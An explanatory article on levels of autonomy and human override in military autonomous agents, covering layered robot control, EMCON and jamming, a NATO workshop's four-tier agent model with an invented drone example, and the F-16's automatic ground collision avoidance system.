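# Tiers of autonomy and human override in military autonomous agents

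## Autonomous agents, layers of control and human override

A military autonomous agent is a machine or computer program that carries out part of a military task on its own once somebody switches it on. Armed forces use such agents to fly aircraft, shoot down incoming missiles and watch over computer networks. The person who supervises or directs an agent is its operator, and an override is anything the operator does to stop, change or replace what the agent is doing or is about to do. Whether an override works depends partly on how engineers built the agent and partly on things they don't control, such as whether a radio signal gets through and whether the operator understands what is going on.

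A 2018 NATO workshop report sorted the actions of military autonomous agents into four tiers, from reflexes that nobody expects to override up to tasks that the agent passes to someone else. The ideas behind this kind of sorting are older, and most come from civilian robotics and from studies of the people who run automated plants.

### What counts as an agent

Some definitions of autonomy are much stricter than others. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) calls a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. Paul Scharre's *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published in the mid-2010s on the national-security website War on the Rocks, requires only that a machine, hardware or software, perform some task by itself after activation. This looser definition covers even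 a toaster, while the stricter one excludes a drone supervised by a pilot. The looser definition suits military machines better because nearly all of them involve a person, and it leaves open what that person can do.

In engineering, an agent repeatedly senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out, pursuing a goal over time while responding to changes around it. A robot vacuum cleaner is a physical example. A software example is a program on a warship's network that reads traffic logs and disconnects any computer whose traffic looks like an intruder's. The program senses through the logs and acts through the network switches. With either kind of agent, a person may need to work out how to stop it and how fast, for example when the vacuum cleaner is heading for the stairs or the program has disconnected the ship's navigation computer.

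### Why engineers build control in layers

Until the mid-1980s, most robot builders arranged control as a chain. Sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to make a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this design. Planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime and invalidate the plan. When a step turned out differently from what the planner had predicted, the robot carried on with the next step anyway. Gat calls one symptom "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop.

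In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Rodney Brooks (1986) of MIT divided the problem differently, into layers of behaviour. The bottom layer only avoided contact with objects, and it worked as a complete control system by itself. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third, still unfinished when he published, sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. Brooks debugged the bottom layer thoroughly and never altered it afterwards. He called the design subsumption because a higher layer takes over the role of a lower one by suppressing its signals.

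The bottom layer avoids obstacles by reflex, without a central planner. One module turns the readings of twelve sonars into a rough map of nearby obstacles. Another halts the robot if the map shows anything directly ahead. A third treats each obstacle as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds the forces up. If the total is large enough, a fourth module turns the robot and drives it away. The wandering layer above chooses a new heading about every ten seconds, adjusts it to avoid obstacles, and sends the result down a wire to replace the run-away command for a fixed time. If the wandering layer sends nothing further, the replacement expires and the bottom layer's commands take effect again.

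The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles, presumably colleagues, were careful to move slowly. Two people together could herd it through doors. Most of the computing happened on a separate machine, which exchanged messages with the robot over a slow radio link. The reflexes therefore depended on the radio, though not on a planner, and that dependence matters a good deal for military use.

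Subsumption was fast, but it seems to have reached a limit. Gat reports no record of its most ambitious product, a robot called Herbert that fetched soda cans, completing a run without a fault. He also quotes two engineers, Hartley and Pipitone, who tried the method and found that even small changes to a low-level behaviour meant redesigning the whole controller. They objected that a lower layer should sometimes override a higher one, whereas in Brooks's scheme the higher layer suppresses the lower. So layering alone doesn't settle who has final control, which depends on which signals the engineer allows to block others.

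By the early 1990s, at least three groups, working more or less separately, had arrived at a compromise with three layers. In Gat's version, the lowest layer, the controller, connects sensors to motors in short loops that must each finish within a small fixed time. It keeps almost no memory, since stored information can be out of date. The sequencer, the layer above, selects which behaviour the controller should run next and keeps track of what has happened. The third layer, the deliberator, searches for plans and predicts their results, which is slower.

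Gat describes Alfred, a robot that was the only entrant to complete a coffee-delivery event at a 1993 contest. Its controller ran one safety rule at all times: back up after a collision while moving forward, stop for a close obstacle, slow down for one farther away, and otherwise speed up gradually. When an obstacle was directly in front, the controller had no information for choosing between left and right, so the sequencer made that choice. Gat also argues that control programs should "fail cognizantly", meaning they should detect their own failures even when they can't prevent them. If a program doesn't detect its failure, no other layer can step in, and the machine won't alert a human that it needs help.

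Speed is the main reason for this separation. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995), in *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, borrow time scales from the psychologist Allen Newell: 1 to 10 milliseconds for biological reactions, a tenth of a second to ten seconds for cognition, and minutes to hours for reasoning. They thought that robots needed a middle layer to connect the fast processes to the slow ones, but conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how it should synchronize the two. Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, compared four traditions of agent design and found them moving towards a similar answer, that an agent in changing surroundings needs something that monitors those surroundings in parallel with the current plan and can take priority over it.

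Gat and Bryson both base their arguments mainly on which designs survived heavy use. This is decent evidence that fast loops need protection from slow planning, but weaker evidence that three is the right number of layers. Gat thinks there is a sound reason for having three. A human operator connected by radio is in effect another layer on top, and usually a slow one.

### Approval, veto and no human part

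Scharre distinguishes three relations between a machine and its operator. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. With a human "on the loop", it performs the function entirely by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. None of this measures how clever the machine is. A landmine is about as simple as a weapon gets, and once somebody has armed it the human is out of the loop. (Legal definitions of autonomous weapons use similar language, and governments dispute them.)

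An agent that needs an operator's approval differs from one that merely allows a veto mainly in what it does when the operator is silent. The first does nothing further, while the second goes ahead. Neither can tell whether the operator agrees, is busy, or is sending orders that aren't getting through. A broken communication link therefore leaves the first agent idle and the second unsupervised. Designers have to choose in advance the agent's default action, which is what it does when no instruction reaches it.

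Researchers have long tried to put these arrangements on a single scale. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves. One level up, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. At higher levels, it acts first and informs the human afterwards, then informs the human only on request, and then only if its own program selects that. At the highest level, it acts alone. Other scales followed, and *Automation framework* (2018), from Deakin University's A2I2, an Australian research group, counts 19 distinct levels across the literature, though a typical scale has no more than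 ten.

A single autonomy level can misrepresent a machine whose functions are automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four kinds of function that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The US Army's Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance programme, for example, supplies infantry with portable attack drones. According to *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025), these drones can loiter, follow a moving target with their own sensors and strike. In most plans for their use, though, a human still selects the target and confirms the attack. This combines highly automated tracking with a low level of automation in the decision to attack.

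The level can also change with circumstances. Bainbridge (1983), writing about process industries, gives the example of a plant where normal running and shut-down are automatic while people handle start-up and anything abnormal. Fisher and colleagues also distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope. A vacuum cleaner that also schedules its own cleaning has a wider scope than one that only avoids the furniture, but widening the scope can lower the level, because the machine may need help with the added function. Scharre would drop the general scale, as the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had already done. He asks which task a machine performs, how complex the machine is and what the human can do about it, and treats the answers as independent.

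The old scale still works well enough for one function at a time, and it is worth knowing for any weapon whether a human must approve its action or can only veto it. But Yamada and Schaefer complained in November 2025 that the US services and their suppliers still had no shared definition of autonomy. Both men acknowledge that they work for companies that sell autonomous systems, and a common standard would shape what the Pentagon buys from such companies. However, their description matches what Scharre found a decade earlier.

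### Emissions control and jamming

An operator has to get a message to an agent to override it at a distance, and usually wants a message from the agent to know whether an override is needed. Two ordinary conditions of war interfere with these messages.

Under emissions control (EMCON), a commander limits radio, radar and other transmissions so that the enemy cannot detect or locate a force. This is necessary even for encrypted messages, because an enemy who can't read a message can still measure the direction it came from, and bearings from two different places give a position. An agent that must not transmit can often still receive, so a distant station may be able to send it a stop order without learning what the agent was doing. When the operator's ship must stay silent instead, the crew may be able to watch the agent misbehave but be unable to intervene without revealing the ship.

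An enemy jams a receiver by transmitting noise or other signals on the frequencies it uses, so that it can't pick out the signal it needs. Because jamming acts on receivers, a jammer near a drone may block the operator's commands while the drone's video still reaches the operator. A force that limits its own transmissions under emission control (EMCON) can prepare its agents beforehand and can break silence if the matter is serious enough. Jamming comes without notice, so the agent has to infer from missing messages that something is wrong. Lost link is the usual name for the state in which an uncrewed system can no longer exchange messages with its operator.

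A broken link prevents human override and also deprives the agent of off-board data, meaning information from outside its own sensors, such as a report that friendly troops have moved into the area. In the mid-2010s Scharre judged that aircraft without communications could already carry out surveillance, jam the enemy or strike fixed targets programmed before take-off, but would still need a human in the loop to strike a target that turned up during the flight. Underwater vehicles already worked without direct supervision, since radio is little use to them and the sea holds few obstacles. In all these cases people still exercised control through limits set before departure, when nobody yet knew what the agent would meet.

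### When there is no override, and when it fails

Sometimes an override is missing because the designers left it out. A car's air bag gives the driver no chance to object, because waiting for consent would make it open too late. Leaving the human out makes sense where the action is narrow and delay would defeat its purpose, but it is much harder to defend where the action can kill the wrong person. In either case, better radios or training would not let the operator intervene, because there is no override command to send.

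In other cases the command exists and fails when somebody needs it. The link may be down, for the reasons above. Or there may be too little time, which a designer can work out beforehand. Let *T* be the time between the agent's warning and the moment when its action can no longer be undone. A veto can work only if

*t*(report) + *t*(notice) + *t*(judge) + *t*(command) + *t*(stop) < *T*

where the terms on the left are the times for the warning to arrive, for the operator to notice it and reach a judgement, for the order to travel back, and for the agent to stop. Suppose that these take one, five, ten, one and two seconds. The total is 19 seconds, and a system that offers a 15-second veto then offers no veto at all, whatever its manual promises. Gat's running researcher had a perfectly good stop button and was losing the same race on foot.

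A lack of knowledge is the hardest failure to see from outside. The operator has a working link and enough time to intervene, but doesn't know that anything is wrong or what to do about it. The National Research Council, in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), described a growing class of jobs in which automation leaves people with very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge examined plants where designers expect such people to take over in abnormal conditions, when the process is hardest to predict. In networked warfare, operators may instead have too much to process. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list information overload first among ten difficulties that military supervisors of automated systems face there. Both idle and overloaded operators can have an override available but no sound basis for using it. Many will then accept the machine's output without enough checking,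 a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

These failures also make one another worse. When an operator regains the link after ten minutes, their picture of events is ten minutes old, and they may need longer to catch up than the agent needs to act.

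## The four-tier model proposed at a NATO workshop

In October 2017 the NATO research group IST-152-RTG held a three-day workshop in Prague on software agents that could defend military computer networks. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) wrote up the discussions in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in April 2018. Its 21 authors came from armed forces, universities, laboratories and defence companies. They gave their own views, so the report is not NATO doctrine.

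Most of the report concerns malware, but in section 7 three of its authors, Benoit LeBlanc, Paul Losiewicz and Sylvain Hourlier, discuss the more general problem of how an operator can work with a distant agent when bandwidth is scarce or EMCON limits transmissions. LeBlanc worked at the École Nationale Supérieure de Cognitique (ENSC), an engineering school in Bordeaux, and Losiewicz at a US Defense Department cybersecurity information centre. Hourlier, a doctor and human-factors specialist, worked at both ENSC and Thales Avionics, part of the French aerospace and defence company Thales.

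They proposed compensating for poor communications by giving agents more autonomy, adjusted to the tactical situation, and set out seven steps for developing such agents. A team first defines the problem, picks a formal notation and fixes a tactical setting. It then works out how to spare the operator's attention despite the limits on communication, decides how to represent knowledge compactly, develops the agents together with their controls, and trains both agents and operators. The four tiers, called the Cognitive Resource Management Model (CRMM), come from the step about sparing the operator's attention.

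### From pilots to agents

The model began as an account of how pilots cope when they have too much to do. Hourlier and Suhir (2014), in *Designing with consideration of the human factor*, discussed crashes of sound aircraft flown by well-trained crews. They suggested that cockpits had become too complex for crews to manage when conditions deteriorate, even if crews do well on a normal day. The industry responded by training crews intensively for very rare emergencies. Hourlier and Suhir wanted designers to start instead from the strategies people already use to save mental effort.

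Thales' company page *Pilot workload and human factors* lists four of these strategies. Pilots practise a task until it becomes routine, which the NATO authors call routinization. They also prepare for actions ahead of time (anticipation), rely on simplified pictures of a situation (schematization), and transfer or postpone tasks (delegation). *Human Factors Drivers Behind Next Generation AV2020 Cockpit Display* (Hourlier, 2015) explains that Thales designed a touchscreen cockpit, Avionics 2020, to make these strategies easier to follow. When Thales showed the demonstrator at the Paris Air Show in June 2013, it said that manufacturers could have the technology ready for commercial aircraft within seven years (Thales, 2013).

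AIN's *Thales Displays 2020-ready Business Jet Cockpit* (2013) describes how this worked in practice. A timeline helped pilots anticipate events such as waypoints and altitude changes. When a pilot told the autopilot to turn to a new heading, the main display showed that heading in blue as a reminder of what the pilot had delegated. If something broke, the display showed the fault's general location, and the pilot could touch the screen for detail. Familiar smartphone gestures, such as pinching to zoom, made the controls quick to learn, so using them soon became routine.

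LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier turned each strategy into a tier of agent behaviour. Routines became reflexes, anticipation became prepared actions with known defaults, schematization became tested procedures, and delegation kept its name. Some of the meanings changed. For example, a pilot delegates to an autopilot, but the agent in the NATO model delegates to a person or another agent.

The NATO model departs further from the psychological idea of a schema than from that of anticipation. *Developing Asap (Anticipation Support for Aeronautical Planning)* (Lini, Favier and colleagues, 2011), which reviews the psychology behind the cockpit work, describes a schema as a mental outline of a situation. When some details are missing, the mind can fill them in with plausible default values. Under the NATO model's third tier, an agent may not do this and has to stop and wait for the real information.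 The second tier is close to the paper's account of anticipation, in which a pilot works out a response to a likely event in advance and then has it ready as a routine.

The tiers also differ from a pilot's strategies in that they mostly save radio messages rather than attention. The model's stated purpose is still to save the operator's attention, and sending fewer messages often does so. But the two goals can conflict, because if an agent works silently for an hour, the operator may then need a lot of effort to find out what it did.

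### What the cockpit tests covered

LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier say they chose the model because Thales had already implemented and tested it in the Avionics 2020 demonstrator, and because it seemed intuitive enough to carry over to agents. The tests involved people flying airliners. In Lini's *L'anticipation et sa représentation dans les interfaces homme-système en aéronautique* (2013), 36 commercial pilots evaluated a planning tool called ASAP in a simulator. Lini had used cockpit recordings and interviews to model what pilots do during the descent and approach to Rio de Janeiro, then built a planning algorithm on that model. In the trial described in *Evaluating Asap (Anticipation Support for Aeronautical Planning)* (Lini, Bey and colleagues, 2013), pilots flew two scenarios with the tool and behaved as they normally would.

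A larger project used the Avionics 2020 simulator to test new displays, and published its main results after the NATO report. In *Charting the Edges of Human Performance*, Kirwan, Wies and colleagues had 20 first officers from one airline approach Bremen with 50 minutes of fuel. The crews had to abandon a landing because of slow traffic ahead, lost part of the electrical system, and then had to choose where to land as fuel ran low. Ten first officers used a basic interface and ten used the new displays, which marked the airports the aircraft could reach with 30 minutes of fuel left or with none (Biella, 2018, *Human Performance Envelope*).

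Pilots with the new displays rated them better for fuel awareness than the other group rated the basic ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). The benefit for overall situation awareness is less certain. Kirwan and colleagues report p = 0.035, but the test value printed beside it (F = 3.265, with 1 and 20 degrees of freedom) corresponds to roughly p = 0.09. Pilots disliked setting the wing flaps on a touchscreen because they couldn't feel the control and had to look at it.

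These are reasonable tests of cockpit displays, but none of them tested a military agent, a jammed radio or an operator supervising a machine at a distance. The Bremen trial also compared sets of displays without separating the four strategies. According to Dubois, in *Thales Pitches FlytX Connected Cockpit For 2022*, the design work led to a product that Thales offers for military transports, among other aircraft, but that product is a set of instruments for pilots. The evidence that the strategies help pilots is therefore modest, and an engineer can learn very little from it about whether the four tiers help someone control a drone.

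### The four tiers in detail

**Reflex routines** are the base tier. The agent senses a condition and acts at once, using only its own sensors. Under EMCON, the agent may send no report and the operator no acknowledgement. LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier presume that the operator cannot override a reflex, so they emphasize knowing the reflexes beforehand. For example, an operator who doesn't know that a drone dives whenever it detects an incoming missile may see a sudden loss of height on the radar and conclude that the drone has crashed.

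**Semi-autonomous subroutines** are actions that engineers prepare in advance. The agent has several, and the operator normally tells it which one to carry out. A one-way message is enough to give this order. If no order comes, the agent uses its own sensors to select a default that the operator already knows. The operator can override the default when communications allow.

This tier works like approval while orders are getting through. Once they stop, the agent can act on its own, as it would under a veto system, but no human can veto its actions. The paper doesn't specify how long the agent should wait before treating silence as a missing order. If the wait is too short, the agent will act independently whenever the radio signal briefly fades, but a long wait leaves it idle while malware spreads.

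**Schemas** are tested procedures, often in the form of decision trees, with points at which the agent needs outside information because its own sensors are not sufficient and it has no default that would let it continue. The paper's example is a missile attack on a target beyond the horizon, which needs targeting data from a satellite. Because the team has tested the procedure in advance, the messages can be short, and a few coordinates may be enough instead of a full discussion.

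**Delegation** begins when the agent detects that it can't do a task, for example because a subroutine won't run or because it can't take part in a schema. It reports this and passes the task to another agent or to a human. Gat similarly advised that control programs should detect their own failures, but delegation also requires the agent to find a replacement. The operator should expect these hand-overs and know which alternatives are available.

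LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier explicitly discuss override only for reflexes and subroutines. The override possibilities in the table for schemas and delegation follow from how those tiers work.

| Tier | What triggers the action | Information that decides it | If no message arrives | Override | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex routine | A condition that the agent senses | The agent's own sensors | The action goes ahead | Presumed impossible | Each reflex and its trigger, in advance |
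| Semi-autonomous subroutine | An order, or the lack of one | The operator's choice, otherwise the agent's own sensors | The agent carries out a known default | Possible if an order can reach the agent in time | The default for each situation |
| Schema | Outside information at a decision point | Off-board data | The agent waits | Withhold the data, or send a stop order | Where the agent will wait, and who supplies the data |
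| Delegation | The agent finds that it cannot do the task | The agent's assessment of its own abilities | No default given | Refuse the task or send it elsewhere | Which people and agents are available |

### An invented flight

In an imaginary example, a drone with one missile leaves a ship to search a stretch of coast. Under emission control (EMCON), it may receive messages but not transmit, except for one short message if it cannot complete a task.

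After 40 minutes the drone meets a jammer, which blocks both satellite navigation and the ship's broadcasts. It switches to inertial navigation, estimating its position from its own measured movements. This switch is a reflex that depends entirely on the drone's sensors and takes a fifth of a second, too little time for anyone to stop it. Losing communications doesn't prevent the reflex, because the loss of a signal set it off. The operator on the ship learns nothing about it.

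Five minutes later the drone's monitoring software finds malware on the camera's computer. Engineers have prepared two subroutines for this, one that disconnects the camera and one that leaves it running under watch so that specialists can study the malware afterwards. The drone waits 30 seconds for an order, receives none and disconnects the camera, which is the default. The 30 seconds were meant to let the operator choose, but the jammer would have blocked the order. Even without a jammer, the operator had no reason to send one, since the drone couldn't report the malware.

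The drone flies out of the jammer's range, and its infrared sensor detects a vehicle whose shape matches a missile launcher on its target list. The drone's attack schema requires outside confirmation that the vehicle is hostile and that no friendly troops are nearby. The ship's latest broadcast doesn't mention the vehicle, so the drone circles. The operator has until the fuel runs out, perhaps 25 minutes, to decide, and can prevent the attack by sending a stop order or by not sending confirmation. If communications fail again, the drone doesn't fire its missile.

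A satellite then spots the same vehicle, and the ship orders a photograph of its markings. The drone's camera is disconnected, so it uses its single message to delegate the job to another drone 12 minutes away. The operator has those 12 minutes to cancel the job or reassign it. If the message doesn't get through, nobody takes the photograph, and the four tiers don't specify what to do next. The drone would need something like a fail-safe, which is a state or action chosen in advance for when an agent can't reach an acceptable decision. Elsewhere, the report describes a separate staged decision process that ends in one.

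Each action on this flight was correct for its tier, but the default response to malware, though reasonable, also left the drone unable to photograph the vehicle. No tier required anyone to weigh the camera against the rest of the mission. An operator who knew the defaults might have foreseen the problem before take-off, but only by thinking through combinations of events.

### Gaps and ambiguities in the model

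The three authors call the CRMM "the most controversial aspect" of their seven steps. They chose it because they wanted a reasonably mature model, and the mature models described people. They concede that human mental processes correspond to those of software only by analogy, and only at the model's lower levels. The analogy can still suggest a useful design, but it doesn't show that what works for people will work in software, because a strategy that relies on how human memory is organised may have no equivalent in a program.

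The model is also presented as a hierarchy, with reflexes as the base and delegation as "the highest level envisioned". It is unclear what increases from bottom to top, since autonomy falls over the first three tiers. The agent acts entirely alone in a reflex, preferably has an order for a subroutine, and can't proceed without outside help in a schema. In delegation it gives the task away, though this requires a fairly good understanding of its own limits.

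The order makes more sense as a ranking by how much communication each tier needs. A reflex needs no messages, a subroutine can use a one-way order but doesn't need one, and schemas depend on incoming data. Delegation requires the agent to transmit, unless the other agent is on the same vehicle. This fits the authors' remark that every tier depends on the EMCON level in effect, although they don't state which levels permit which tiers. Radio silence would therefore affect delegation most, even though the authors designed the model for forces that have to stay silent.

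A more practical gap is that the model includes no test for which actions may be reflexes. Switching to inertial navigation is a good candidate because it is quick and reversible, and it hurts nobody. But under the model's definition, firing at an approaching aircraft could also be a reflex.

The word "presumed" is also ambiguous. LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier write that operators are presumed unable to override reflexes. This could mean that the agent should have no stop command for a reflex, or that it has one but they assume radio silence will keep anybody from using it. They call reflexes purely autonomous, which supports the first reading, but place them in "communications-constrained environments", which supports the second. Restoring the link could make an override possible only under the second reading, and only if the order arrives before the reflex finishes.

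With subroutines, an enemy can influence the agent's actions without breaking into it. Jamming the orders makes the agent switch to its default, which an enemy who has watched earlier flights may know. The default is also a prediction, made before departure, about what will be sensible later. Lini and colleagues cite research on air traffic controllers suggesting that people forecast the near future fairly well, but that uncertainty rises steeply beyond a certain point. A default that has to hold for two minutes is therefore safer than one that has to hold for two hours.

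Schemas look like the safest tier for weapons because a missing message stops the agent, but the message need not be a human's permission. It could be satellite data from an automatic system with no human involved, and false data from an enemy might also meet the requirement. A designer who wants a human to approve an attack has to make that approval one of the required inputs. Waiting is also a problem for systems that need a stable connection to decide quickly but must work where connections are unreliable. In their part of the report, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar call it debatable whether agents in such systems are worth the extra training, changes to procedures and certification.

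The model is still useful because it requires designers to decide, for each action, what will happen when an agent loses radio contact, and to tell the operator beforehand. But it is a research proposal, and LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier call for detailed simulations, prototypes and real training exercises. They warn that people and agents may affect each other in unanticipated ways, and they expect simulations of agents alone to be easier and more reliable than simulations of agents and people together.

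### Limits on lethality, impact and reach

Other contributors to the report addressed the harm an agent might do, and their proposals fill some of the gaps in the four tiers. Thomas and Drašar expect any agent in a lethal system to face either much closer scrutiny or tighter limits on its actions. They suggest teaming the agent with a human who has final authority over lethal decisions. They also suggest physically separating the weapons from the agent, so that even an agent that has gone wrong cannot fire them. Learning software would then control only the non-lethal part of the system.

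Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner assess risk by impact and reach. Impact is the unintended harm that the affected system could cause, and reach is how far that harm could extend. For a weapon, impact is the damage it can do and reach is its range. They give no formula, but they require that reach not exceed what the mission needs. For the warship program that disconnects suspicious computers, impact could include the loss of navigation, and reach covers every computer that the program can cut off. If the mission requires the program to protect only the office network, engineers can deny it access to the navigation computers.

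An agent's reach is easy to underestimate. Blowers, Harney and Wehner cite Stuxnet, malware designed for a specific target system that spread beyond it and had unintended effects elsewhere. An agent on an isolated machine can seem contained in the same way. They advise caution about assuming that software boundaries will contain a networked agent, because it may be able to reach every connected device.

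Blowers, Harney and Wehner describe two ways to prevent harm. Bounded autonomy restricts the agent from outside, for example with a mechanical limit on a vehicle's range, restricted network access, a manual override or a requirement for outside input before the agent acts. The last two correspond closely to subroutines and schemas. The other approach is to give the agent ethical rules and let it guide itself. Researchers disagree about how soon to apply restrictions. Some want boundaries from the start, while others would first let an agent learn freely in simulation, in case it finds solutions no human would consider. Blowers, Harney and Wehner treat restriction as the first design decision, although they admit that a heavily restricted agent may fail to do its job.

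Their doubts about ethical rules are persuasive. Even if engineers manage to build an agent that obeys the Geneva Conventions, it still has to recognise human beings, and its sensors may break or an enemy may deceive them. Someone might also corrupt the rules. As a safeguard, they suggest that any change to the rules could make the agent destroy itself, and perhaps the device it controls. This would prevent one kind of misuse, but it would also let an enemy destroy the device by tampering with the rules.

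Bounded autonomy matters most for reflexes, since supervision comes too late for them. A workable test would be to allow an action as a reflex only if its impact and reach are small, so that it can do only limited harm when it fires by mistake. The test would have to cover groups of agents as well as single ones. Blowers, Harney and Wehner don't apply their ideas to the four tiers, but they give the example of network gateways that each slow down when one source suddenly sends a lot of traffic. This is sensible for one gateway, but if every gateway has the same reflex, an emergency that produces a burst of traffic could slow the whole network just when people need it most.

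Physical separation gives the firmest protection of these measures because it doesn't depend on the agent's software working properly. But the person who controls the weapon may still rely on the agent's sensors and its interpretation of their data, so a mistaken agent can mislead that person into firing. Separation also keeps the learning agent away from the weapon without necessarily putting a person in charge of it. Thomas and Drašar would let either a person or "more conventional means" control the lethal part, so a ship's gun could still fire automatically under a fixed program.

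## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It is a reflex under the NATO model because it acts immediately on onboard data without anyone's permission, though the pilot can override it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot was turning his F-16 at nearly 9g, or nine times the force of gravity, when he passed out. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed "two recover" three times, and a recorded voice in the cockpit told the student to pull up, but he was unconscious and could not respond. At about the third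 call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The instructor couldn't tell whether the system had acted or the student had woken up until they watched the cockpit recording, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's *Airman Magazine*. Both had happened. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, explains that the student came round during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

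### From prediction to pull-up

Auto GCAS works out the aircraft's position and height and compares its predicted path with an onboard digital terrain map. Under the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list, the computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, rather than simply extending its current path. It acts when the recovery path touches the terrain plus a safety buffer. A fast, steep dive therefore triggers a recovery at a greater height than a slow, shallow one.

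The designers still had to decide how long the system could wait before intervening. They measured this in "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their timing and anxiety. The designers used these results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up before the time available fell below that limit, so an intervention after that point shouldn't be a nuisance. In the Arizona dive, which averaged more than 900 feet per second, 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet.

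The system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g until the aircraft will clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. This is the F-16's only automatic recovery manoeuvre. Engineers could verify it in advance, and it resembles what pilots learn to do.

None of this needs a radio link, so jamming the pilot's communications does not affect it. Jamming satellite navigation might, since Shapiro describes the prediction as based on GPS positions. Under the requirements, Auto GCAS must not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, so by default it then leaves the pilot in control.

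### Testing, service record and failures

Engineers had a working version by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that an earlier study gave no flying hours, so nobody could turn its accident counts into rates. He obtained the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults. Shapiro reports that a later test programme, completed in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 flights without a failure.

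The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 Block 40 and 50 aircraft in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. That count is undated, but it is higher than an earlier AFRL count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, which dated the latest confirmed save to July 2020. Lockheed Martin claims 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved.

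Much less public evidence exists about failures. In 2016 the squadron that had tested the system was still testing fixes for problems found in service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin counts saves but gives no figures for unnecessary fly-ups or for crashes that the system failed to prevent. This makes it difficult to check AFRL's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground. Mapes made a similar complaint about missing denominators.

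Taiwan's older F-16s lack Auto GCAS because they have analogue flight controls and the system needs digital ones. In December 2025 the pilot of one of these aircraft, an F-16V, passed out at 20,000 feet and fell to 6,000 before another pilot's calls woke him. A month later, another F-16V without the system crashed into the sea and its pilot died. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against blaming the fatal crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the United States released new flight-control software for joint testing in July 2026.

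### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order determines what the system does when the requirements conflict. By putting collision prevention last, the designers accepted some preventable crashes in return for fewer dangerous or unwelcome interventions.

Under "do no harm", Auto GCAS must not make the aircraft uncontrollable or exceed what the aircraft and pilot can withstand. It stays inactive during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could endanger both aircraft, and when the F-16 is flying too slowly to complete the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues also consider a broken navigation unit that misreports which way is up. The system could then roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it has to detect such faults and not start the manoeuvre.

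"Do not interfere" means the system must let pilots fly normally, including when they need to fly low, dive at targets or keep close formation. It doesn't activate during landings. Pilots can also choose between a normal mode and a minimum mode, which uses smaller buffers for low-level flight but gives less protection.

The designers had a practical reason for this restraint. During development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A version that intervened more readily might therefore prevent fewer crashes in service, even if it could prevent more in theory.

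### Why the pilot can override it

A pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or turn the system off. Researchers who studied its introduction found that the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier had a distant agent in mind when they presumed that nobody could override a reflex. The F-16's pilot sits inside the aircraft, so no warning or stop order has to cross a radio link, and an alert pilot already knows roughly where the ground is and what the aircraft is doing. Auto GCAS therefore suggests that the presumption depends on distance and time, and that a reflex can have a stop command when somebody is close enough to use it.

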